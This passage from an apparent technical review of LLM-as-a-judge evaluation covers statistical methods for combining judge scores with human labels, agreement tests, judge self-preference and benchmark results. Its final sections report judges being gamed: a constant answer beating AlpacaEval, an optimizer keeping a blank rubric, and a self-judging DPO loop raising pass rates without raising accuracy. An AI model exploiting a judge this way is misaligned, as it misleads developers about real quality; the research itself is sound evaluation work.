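Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers from model B. On another 200 answers, it passes 79% and people pass 61%. The estimated share of model B's answers that people would pass is 78 + (61 − 79) = 60%. This estimate is right on average, whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the 200 answers are drawn at random from the same source as the 10,000.

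A poor judge can add more noise than information, so an improved version gives its scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar J - \bar j)$$

Here $\bar h$ and $\bar j$ are the human and judge averages on the small set, and $\bar J$ is the judge's average on the large one. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. If judge scores are so plentiful that $\bar J$ hardly varies, the variance of the estimate is

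$$\frac{\text{Var}(h) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(h,j) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(j)}{n}$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(h,j)/\text{Var}(j)$, which gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = (1 - r^2)\,\frac{\text{Var}(h)}{n}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between human labels and judge scores. Human labels alone would give a variance of $\text{Var}(h)/n$, so with the judge's help each label is worth $1/(1-r^2)$ labels. With $r = 0.7$, that is 1.96, and the judge saves about half the labelling.

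If half the labels are positive and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the correlation $r$ equals twice the agreement rate minus one.

| Agreement | Correlation $r$ | Worth of each human label | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.26 | 81% |

GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, so even on that benchmark a careful evaluation would need about half the usual number of human labels. Because experts disagree with each other, a model judge probably can't reach 95% agreement with them on such questions.

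The judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones does less well. When 60% of a model's answers are good, this judge agrees with people 82% of the time, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.62 with theirs, and it reduces the number of human labels needed by 38%. Scoring another million answers with it would not help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human-labelled set.

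Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no labels, no other unbiased method that uses only these two sets of scores has a lower variance than PPI. In the earlier projects they reviewed, PPI rarely raised the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it.

### The factor-of-two limit

A very accurate judge could still save most of the labelling. The main result in Dorner and colleagues' paper is that this can't happen when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, which is often the situation when a developer has just trained a new leading model. They call any method that removes a judge's average error "debiasing", and their theorem has these conditions:

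- The human labels and the judge's scores are both yes-or-no.
- People label a random sample of the answers, and the judge can score any number of others.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the scores, ignoring what each prompt is about.
- The judge's agreement with the correct labels is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's answers that are good.

Under these conditions, $r^2$ is at most one half, so debiasing can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

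For example, suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are good and 10 are bad. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 10 mistakes. The most informative judge that makes 10 mistakes rejects all the bad answers and 10 of the good ones. All 80 answers it accepts are good, but half of the 20 it rejects are also good.

Without the judge, the variance per answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the 20 rejected answers are uncertain, and the variance falls to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the developer still needs 56% as many labels. For a model with 99% good answers, the figure is 50.5%, and it approaches 50% as the share of good answers approaches 100%.

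Most judges with the same accuracy save fewer human labels. A judge that accepts every answer also agrees with people 90% of the time, but it saves none, because it gives good and bad answers the same score. If a model correctly answers every question the judge would, and others too, as in the reversed ranking above, a human label used with the judge is worth at most 1.125 labels used alone.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on real models. On MMLU, the worth of a label stayed below two unless a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no score with the probability it assigned to an answer raised the worth a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it then rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but not for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5.

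The limit compares the judge's accuracy at judging with the model's accuracy at answering, so it doesn't apply where judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum worth of a label rises to four, and with a tenth as many mistakes it rises to 20. A judge may well have this advantage if it has reference solutions, only has to check a flaw someone has already pointed out in a proof, or was specially trained on plentiful labels.

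The theorem often does not apply to pairwise comparisons either. A model that wins 55% of its comparisons scores only 55%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The saving in human labels then depends only on how well the judge's verdicts correlate with people's, and disagreement among people lowers that correlation.

Another possible way around this limit is to divide the questions into groups and use the judge most where it is strongest. Dorner and colleagues tried this with MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, it never more than doubled the effective number of labels in any subject, but when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, it did so in six subjects.

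The same mathematics applies to human judges, so if crowdworkers are no more accurate than the model they assess, their labels can't replace more than half of the experts' labels either.

### Accepting some bias for less noise

The theorem covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias in return for less noise. They don't mention the theorem, but it doesn't apply to their method because of that bias.

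Shen and colleagues estimate three rates together: how often a model fails, how often the judge flags those failures, and how often it wrongly flags good answers. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the rates that make all the human labels and judge scores most probable. With few human labels, the estimates of the judge's two rates may be implausible, so Shen and colleagues restrict them to ranges calculated from the human-labelled answers. This makes the method *constrained* maximum likelihood estimation.

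For instance, if the judge flagged 18 of 20 failures that people had found, the allowed range for the first rate would be about 78% to 94%. If it flagged 180 of 200, the range would narrow to about 87% to 92%.

Their analysis shows how much a judge's usefulness depends on knowing its error rates. Suppose a developer has 200 human labels and 10,000 scores from the judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and 60% of the model's answers are good. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, each human label would be worth about 20 labels used without the judge. If the developer has to estimate those rates from the same 200 labels, each is worth only 1.6.

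Assuming the judge's detection and false-alarm rates is risky, because a wrong assumption causes a bias that more judge scores will not remove. The false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. If a model fails 5% of the time, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate biases the result 19 times as much as the same error in the detection rate.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two real tasks. In one, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether a small model had classified toxic comments correctly. In the other, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether answers from Alpaca-7B were unsafe. On both tasks, the constrained method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI and similar methods. Dividing the answers into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimating the judge's error rates separately for each group reduced the average squared error by up to about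 23% on toxic comments and 30% on unsafe answers. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

For an unbiased method, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to about 10% more labels and a 30% reduction to about 43% more. The method is a useful addition to PPI, and in favourable cases the two together could increase the effective number of labels by more than a factor of two. But the judges were at least about ten times the size of the models they assessed, so the experiments don't test the case the theorem covers. The method also needs human labels to set its ranges.

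### The alternative annotator test

Developers often want to know something simpler: whether a judge is good enough to take a human rater's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person, and for each item compare how well that person and the judge match the remaining raters.
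2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share.
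5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the judge does better than the left-out person on 22 of 100 items, the person does better on 18, and they tie on 60. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.82 and the person's is 0.78, or 0.58 after subtracting the 0.2 allowance for an expert. The average of the judge's shares over all the raters is called the "advantage probability". Most of the 0.82 in this example comes from ties, so a high value does not necessarily mean that the judge won decisively.

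Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed the test on eight of them, and with a few examples added to the prompt, at least one passed on a ninth. On the tenth, MT-Bench, no model beat any of the experts. GPT-4o's advantage probability was 0.77, and it matched the majority 68% of the time. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. Each item had only about two human labels, which left roughly one to compare with when a person was left out, and differences are hard to detect when raters disagree a lot. But by this standard, MT-Bench, the best-known dataset used to argue for replacing human raters, doesn't justify replacing them.

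Results also varied within a task. All the models passed the questions about colour in photographs of skin lesions, but they struggled with those about asymmetry and irregular borders.

Bamberger and colleagues applied the test to GPT-5-mini's judgments of arguments for banning single-use plastics and got the 84.1% advantage probability mentioned earlier. Participants had to choose one of two arguments, so the judge and a participant tied whenever they chose the same one, and the 84.1% includes those ties. Each of the 288 participants saw only 10 of the 50 pairs, but the test's usual formula needs at least 30 items per person, so the overall probability is more informative here than a count of how many participants the judge beat.

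Labels often come from large groups of raters who each label a few items, so Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for such groups in *AltRA-Test*, with help from all three designers of the original. Their version repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It measures agreement before and after the swap with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. The judge passes if the rise in disagreement is significantly below 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. For example, if alpha is 0.4 among people, disagreement is 0.6, so alpha must fall by less than 0.06.

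Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task, so passing on one kind of question is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another. About 100 items were often enough for the test, or at least 300 human labels.

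They recommend the test only where alpha among people is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for a judge to match. Alpha was 0.118 for the arguments about plastics, though the majority vote there is still fairly reliable because there were nearly 58 votes per pair.

### Checking a judge that has passed

A judge passes such a test on one sample of answers, with one prompt and one model version. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that clinicians should keep reviewing a random sample of the notes a judge approves. Sending them only the notes the judge marks as uncertain would not be enough, because it can't refer a note for an error it doesn't detect. They cite a study in which eight judge designs could barely tell a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed. Telling judges to check for completeness did not solve the problem, though checking each fact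 in the conversation against the note helped.

Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before reaching their own. In a study of mammogram readings, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The review also has to be fairly large when errors are rare. If clinicians check 300 randomly chosen notes that the judge approved and find nothing wrong, up to about 1% of the approved notes could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence.

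## Where judges and people disagree

A review like this shows a hospital how often its own judge is wrong. Developers more often rely on a published agreement rate, such as the "over 80%" that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. That figure doesn't show which answers the judge and the people disagreed on, or which of them was wrong.

### Easy pairs raise the average

On MT-Bench, GPT-4's judgments matched people's more often when the two models being compared differed more in quality. With ties excluded, Zheng and colleagues found agreement of about 70% for evenly matched models and nearly 100% for pairs in which one model almost always won. A test set with equal numbers of these two kinds of pairs would produce the often-cited figure of about 85%.

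The overall 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, or 0.49 with ties included, but 70% agreement on evenly matched models gives only 0.40. Much of the agreement on very unequal models would also be expected by chance. If people and the judge each prefer the same model 95% of the time, 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.47.

In a self-judging loop, one model writes all the answers to a prompt, so its judge mostly compares evenly matched answers. Taking the best and worst of several answers should widen the difference somewhat, but such a judge would probably agree with people closer to 70% of the time than 85%.

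### Replacing the judge

Developers regularly replace their judge with a newer or larger model, which can change a benchmark's results even if the answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of upgrade, from small to large Qwen3 models and from older to newer MiniMax releases. They made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models on three sets of answer pairs. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant improvement in only two, both from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter one.

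The effect of size also depended on the test. Going from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on the misleading pairs in LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on PandaLM's ordinary comparisons fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. No judge was best on every test. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro on the Chatbot Arena votes with 74.2%.

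Rankings of whole models vary less between judges, but an individual model's rank can still depend on the judge. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four judges from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to score answers to 74 legal questions of the kind a magistrate faces. The judges largely agreed on the order of the models, but Claude Opus 4.5 placed DeepSeek-V3.2 three ranks lower than the consensus did, and Gemini 3 Pro placed a Qwen3 model three ranks higher.

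Judges with nearly the same kappa can make different kinds of mistakes. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.726 with legal experts and GPT-5.4 had 0.715. But the Gemini and Claude judges wrongly failed an item more than three times as often as they wrongly passed one, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. *Legal Research Bench* uses GPT-5.4 because an answer must satisfy every item on a list to pass. A judge that wrongly rejected 5% of satisfied items would pass only about 60% of answers that satisfy every item on a ten-item list.

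### Repeatable scores that don't match people's

A judge that gives every answer 60 out of 100 is perfectly consistent, but its scores can't separate good answers from bad ones. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found something close to this in two small judge models that can run on a personal computer. A small version of GPT-2 wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people and the two judges scored each answer from 0 to 100, with each judge scoring every answer three times.

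| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over people's score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Agreement with people varied by type of question. The correlation between Llama-3-8B's scores and people's was 0.592 on factual questions but close to zero (0.026) in maths. Answer length didn't explain the low correlations. Disagreement among people can't explain them either, because the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another.

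The experiment used very weak answers and judges that are now old, so it is a poor guide to current large models. But Meta-Rewarding also started from an instruction-trained Llama-3-8B. It averaged 11 scores for each answer, but averaging can't correct an error that all the scores share.

Yang and colleagues measured how much several votes from one judge add. They estimated the correlation $\rho$ between a judge's errors on repeated attempts. A standard approximation for the number of independent votes that $K$ correlated votes are worth is

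$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

On LLMBar, the Qwen3 judges' errors had a correlation $\rho$ between 0.944 and 0.972. At 0.95, five votes carry as much information as 1.04 independent ones. The MiniMax judges' errors had a lower correlation, roughly 0.7, but at that level five votes are still equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

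Debate between two judges had a larger effect. When Qwen3-4B debated with GLM-5.1 for up to three rounds, accuracy on LLMBar rose by 24.3 points to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 reached 90.0% alone, so the weaker judge may have just adopted its verdicts. The program also counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A, and the researchers didn't record how often this happened. Some of the gain could therefore come from formatting errors that disappeared in later rounds.

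### Pairs with one correct answer

A model judge and a person can disagree about a travel post without either being wrong. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using pairs in which one answer is objectively right.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that a judge should first check whether each answer addresses the question, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2" because it addresses the question. "Madrid" is better than both because it is also correct, even if it is written plainly.

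The researchers built their 350 pairs from difficult questions with known answers:

1. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
2. A program checked the answers, and GPT-4o-mini checked them again so that a correct answer in an unusual format would not count as wrong.
3. The researchers kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer and paired the two.

The same model wrote both answers, so a judge can't identify the right one by recognising a better model's style. The set contains 154 knowledge questions, 98 reasoning problems, 56 maths problems and 42 coding tasks.

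A judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. With the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, 80.9%. A judge that guessed separately each time and never declared a tie would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so the 50% guessing rate that Tan and colleagues use is too high for these judges. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 40.9% was therefore not worse than guessing. Reward models score each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect their verdicts and 50% is the right baseline for them.

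JudgeBench can no longer distinguish the best judges well, because the strongest ones in Norman and colleagues' 2026 audit scored above 95%.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether judging an answer is easier than producing one, which matters for self-judging loops. For three of four models, the overall solving and judging scores were within about two points of each other. Judging seemed easier in maths, where GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the problems and judged 75.0% of the answer pairs correctly. It seemed harder in coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the tasks but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

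The second experiment used pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Claude evidently had particular trouble telling its own right answers from its wrong ones, an ability that a self-judging loop requires. But the pairs came only from questions that Claude answered inconsistently, so a typical set of its answers would be easier to judge than this result suggests.

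### Style against substance

In *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the right and wrong answers can differ by a single word. One example is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 points. It gave 4.47 to a copy with "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

The researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer to each chat question, then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to add factual errors. People checked both versions. For maths and coding, GPT-4o answered each question repeatedly until it had produced both a right and a wrong answer. Each safety pair contains a suitable answer and either a harmful one or a needless refusal.

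Every answer exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. Both answers have the same style in three of them. The right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in three "easy" comparisons and less elaborate in three "hard" ones.

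| Model used to score answers | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of the nearly 40 models tested, but it did worse than chance on hard comparisons, with an accuracy of only 28.4% on those in maths. An actor trained on those scores would often learn to prefer a well-presented wrong solution. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern, so it presumably favoured short, plain answers. A correction that assumes every judge likes long answers would make a judge like SOLAR worse.

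This weakness has become much smaller. Skywork-Reward-V2, the starting point for J-Zero's Judge, got about 85% of the hard comparisons right even before J-Zero trained it. It is no larger than the 2024 model, so most of the improvement probably came from better training data.

### One right answer out of four

In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), judges have to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A judge with an independent 90% chance of preferring the correct answer to each wrong one would choose correctly in about 73% of cases. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so judges are less likely to have seen them in training.

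Five of the benchmark's six categories test factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The sixth contains questions with several equally good answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a judge should score every real colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones. If the judge scored red well above the other correct colours, training could teach an actor to answer "red" every time.

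In 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average score at 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. Precise instructions were the hardest category, with Skywork's model scoring 66.3% and Claude Opus 4 scoring 41.9%. Yet a simple program can check some of these instructions, such as whether an answer contains the letter "u".

Some labels are more objective than others. A program checked whether answers followed the precise instructions, but two language models judged factual accuracy, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both models agreed. The labels could therefore include errors that both models made.

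### Finding the error

The strongest judges can now easily choose the better of two answers, so newer tests measure whether they can find mistakes. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested models on finding faulty steps in worked solutions. GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 73.7. Claude was usually right when it reported an error (81.7%), but it found only 62.5% of the errors. On JudgeBench, however, Claude Opus 4.6 was far ahead of GPT-5.4 when Norman and colleagues tested them with step-by-step reasoning switched off. *Reasoning Jury* set it to high, so the order of the judges may depend on the settings as well as the task.

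Model judges of mathematical proofs still disagree with human graders fairly often. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 matched people's pass-or-fail decisions 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much, did at least as well within the margin of error. But Claude ranked proofs more as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.715, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for cheaper judges. A cheap judge may be good enough to filter out bad proofs but worse at ranking the rest.

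### Experts and a judge on business decisions

Some professional questions have no single right answer, but experts can still recognise good work. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 specialists wrote 413 questions about European business decisions, based on cases from their own careers. Six models answered them, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. The experts scored five qualities from 1 to 5, checked the answer against a list of requirements, and ranked all six answers. Grading the six answers to one question took about five hours.

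The researchers then gave the same job to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not one of the six models. Its average scores ranked the six models in the same order as the experts' did, but the gaps between the averages were different.

| Model | Experts' score | Judge's score | Requirements met, experts | Requirements met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
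| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The experts scored the best model 1.10 points above the worst, and the judge scored it 1.82 points above. A developer relying on the judge would have chosen the right model but overestimated its lead by about two-thirds. A model judge could also overestimate a real improvement when it measures the progress of a self-judging loop.

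The judge also agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings match, was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between the judge and an expert. Tau depends only on the order of the answers, so a wider spread of scores alone can't raise it, although Arnal and colleagues dismiss the result as an artefact of the judge's widely spread scores. More likely, the judge ranked the models consistently from question to question, while each expert also had personal preferences. That would make the judge a good predictor of the average expert, but it wouldn't capture why particular experts disagree.

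### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A judge can also depart from human opinion by favouring its own answers. Zheng and colleagues suspected this in 2023 but couldn't separate bias from quality. The best-known later study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), used summaries of news articles. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), which tries to reduce the bias by altering a model's internal activity, reports that the 2024 study found leading models could recognise their own summaries and favoured them. The better a model was at recognising its own work, the more strongly it preferred it, and fine-tuning increased both recognition and preference.

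However, a model that writes the best summaries should prefer them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's assessment of its own answers with those of three uninvolved models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), and counts as bias only how much more favorable the judge's assessment is. The method depends on those three models being right, and they may share biases with the judge.

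Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that models tend to both answer hard questions wrongly and judge answers to them poorly. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may therefore be guessing rather than favoring itself.

They first separate credit that a judge has earned from credit it hasn't. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which its answer really is better, $L$ the probability that it votes for itself in those cases, and $I$ the probability that it votes for itself in the others. Then

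$$\text{Bias} = (1-a)\,I - a\,(1-L)$$

The first term is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer isn't better, and the second is how often it votes against its own answer when that answer is better. Suppose a judge's answer is better 60% of the time, and it votes for itself in 90% of those cases and in 40% of the rest. It then votes for itself 70% of the time, which is 10 points more often than its answer is better, so its bias is 10 points.

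The researchers measure how much of the 40% is real self-preference by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement 35% of the time, only five percentage points depend on who wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and nine datasets. About half of the findings lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The team attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty on hard questions, though the paper's abstract describes that figure differently.

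The corrected results show a pattern that isn't visible in the uncorrected ones. These figures are for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, in cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
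| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but more of those mistakes depended on who had written the answer. Gemma-2-9B had an even larger excess, 22.9 points. Some of this could reflect answer quality, because the comparison matched answers by whether they lost to the same reference answer, not by how badly they lost. A large model's worse answers may be better than other models' worse answers. Model judges also decided which AlpacaEval answers were worse.

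A newer model shows self-preference in a different form. In *K-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and two other judges scored answers to scientists' requests. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average of 7.90, slightly less than the 8.10 they got from the other judges. But it gave the other models 5.06, while the other judges gave them 6.09. Its self-preference is the difference between the two gaps:

$$(7.90 - 8.10) - (5.06 - 6.09) = 0.83$$

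GPT-5.6 Sol's marks for itself looked modest on their own, but it marked Claude Opus 5 down by 1.82 points relative to the other judges. Without human scores, the test can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol noticed real faults that the other judges missed, and that its own answers had fewer such faults.

### Judges related to the model they grade

Self-preference may extend to models related to the judge. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored its smaller relative GPT-5.6 Luna only 0.43 points below the other judges' average. It gave Claude Opus 5 a much larger deduction. *Legal Research Bench* reports no such leniency, on the grounds that each judge agreed with experts least on models from its own company. This is weak evidence, because a lenient judge would also disagree with the experts, and it matters more whether the judge scored those models too high or too low.

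A similar problem in training is called "preference leakage." If a developer trains a model on text from GPT-4o and then has GPT-4o grade the model's outputs, GPT-4o may reward habits the model learned from it. The later test of Self-Rewarding had this weakness because it used GPT-4o in both roles.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) looked for preference leakage in models that coach dental hygiene students. The researchers trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5, and five judges scored the results. Leakage should have made judges related to Claude Sonnet 5 more generous, relative to the other judges, as the training data grew. The researchers did not detect this trend, or any judge favouring its own model family. But the test was small and no dental expert graded the answers, so it can't rule out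 a modest effect.

A judge closely related to the actor can also be useful. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked considerably worse when the reward model and the actor came from different lines of models, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score was not always the best for training. A developer might reasonably use a related judge in training and an unrelated one to measure the result.

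In a self-judging loop, the model writes every answer it compares, so if it added half a point to all its own writing, both scores in each pair would rise equally and DPO's training data would not change. Self-preference matters only if some of the model's answers benefit more than others. This is plausible because later research, as DeShong and colleagues note, has linked self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. A judge that rewards familiarity would favour the model's most typical answers over unusual ones of the same quality, and repeated training could then make its answers more alike.

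### How much people disagree

Defenders of model judges reply that people are also inconsistent and influenced by length, formatting and position. No judge can agree with everyone when people disagree with each other, so 100% agreement is the wrong standard.

A short calculation shows what the standard should be. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a perfect judge, which always picks the popular answer, agrees with a random person with probability $p$. On MT-Bench, two people agreed 81% of the time, leaving out ties. Two extreme cases fit this figure:

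- If $p$ is the same for every pair, it must be about 0.89, and a perfect judge would agree with people 89% of the time.
- If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 38% of the pairs must be even splits, and a perfect judge would reach only 81%.

The ceiling on a judge's agreement with human preferences is somewhere between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's 85% left later judges little room for improvement, even if excluding its inconsistent verdicts raised that figure slightly.

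The ceiling varies from task to task. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.967 for GPT-2's simple answers but only 0.29 for the business experts in *EuroExec*. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.34 with an individual rater's would therefore be doing badly on the first task and well on the second. Averaging several people's scores raises the ceiling because some of their differences cancel out.

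Human disagreement doesn't explain every error. When Zheng and colleagues excluded ties on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with one another on 94% to 96% of battles but with voters on only 83% to 87%. Noisy votes could explain the gap, but so could tastes or mistakes that the judges shared, and one vote per battle isn't enough to tell which. Tiwari found a similar pattern where people were almost unanimous, so noisy ratings were not a plausible explanation. The two small judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with the human ratings, so the judges must have shared some of their mistakes.

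On difficult questions with a known answer, human votes may be the wrong standard. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers can't reliably check a complicated proof or program in the time they have, and may choose the longer or more plausible-sounding answer. If voters picked the correct answer 80% of the time, a judge that was always right would agree with them on only 80% of pairs, and a judge that copied their mistakes would score higher.

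## Whether judge scores stay accurate when a model is trained on them

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, higher than any real model on the leaderboard. AlpacaEval's judge ranks ordinary models much as people do, but the researchers designed this answer to exploit it. Training on a judge's scores can have a similar effect unintentionally, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, including those the judge overrates.

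*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 every time. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the placeholder.

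### An answer key that the judge never sees

To find out whether training exploits a judge's mistakes, researchers need a measure of quality that is not used in training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that each have a single number as the answer. A program checked the model's final answers against the correct ones, and the results were not shown to the judge or used in training. Zhou calls this check a hidden anchor.

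In each round of the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged whether each answer was correct, without a reference answer. The preference data for DPO paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected.

Zhou had the model answer with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

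On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model could solve nearly all of these school maths problems, when it still got about four in five wrong. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

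### Deriving the judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. It depends on three quantities:

- $a$ is the model's accuracy.
- $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts.
- $m$ is its miss rate, the share of correct answers it rejects.

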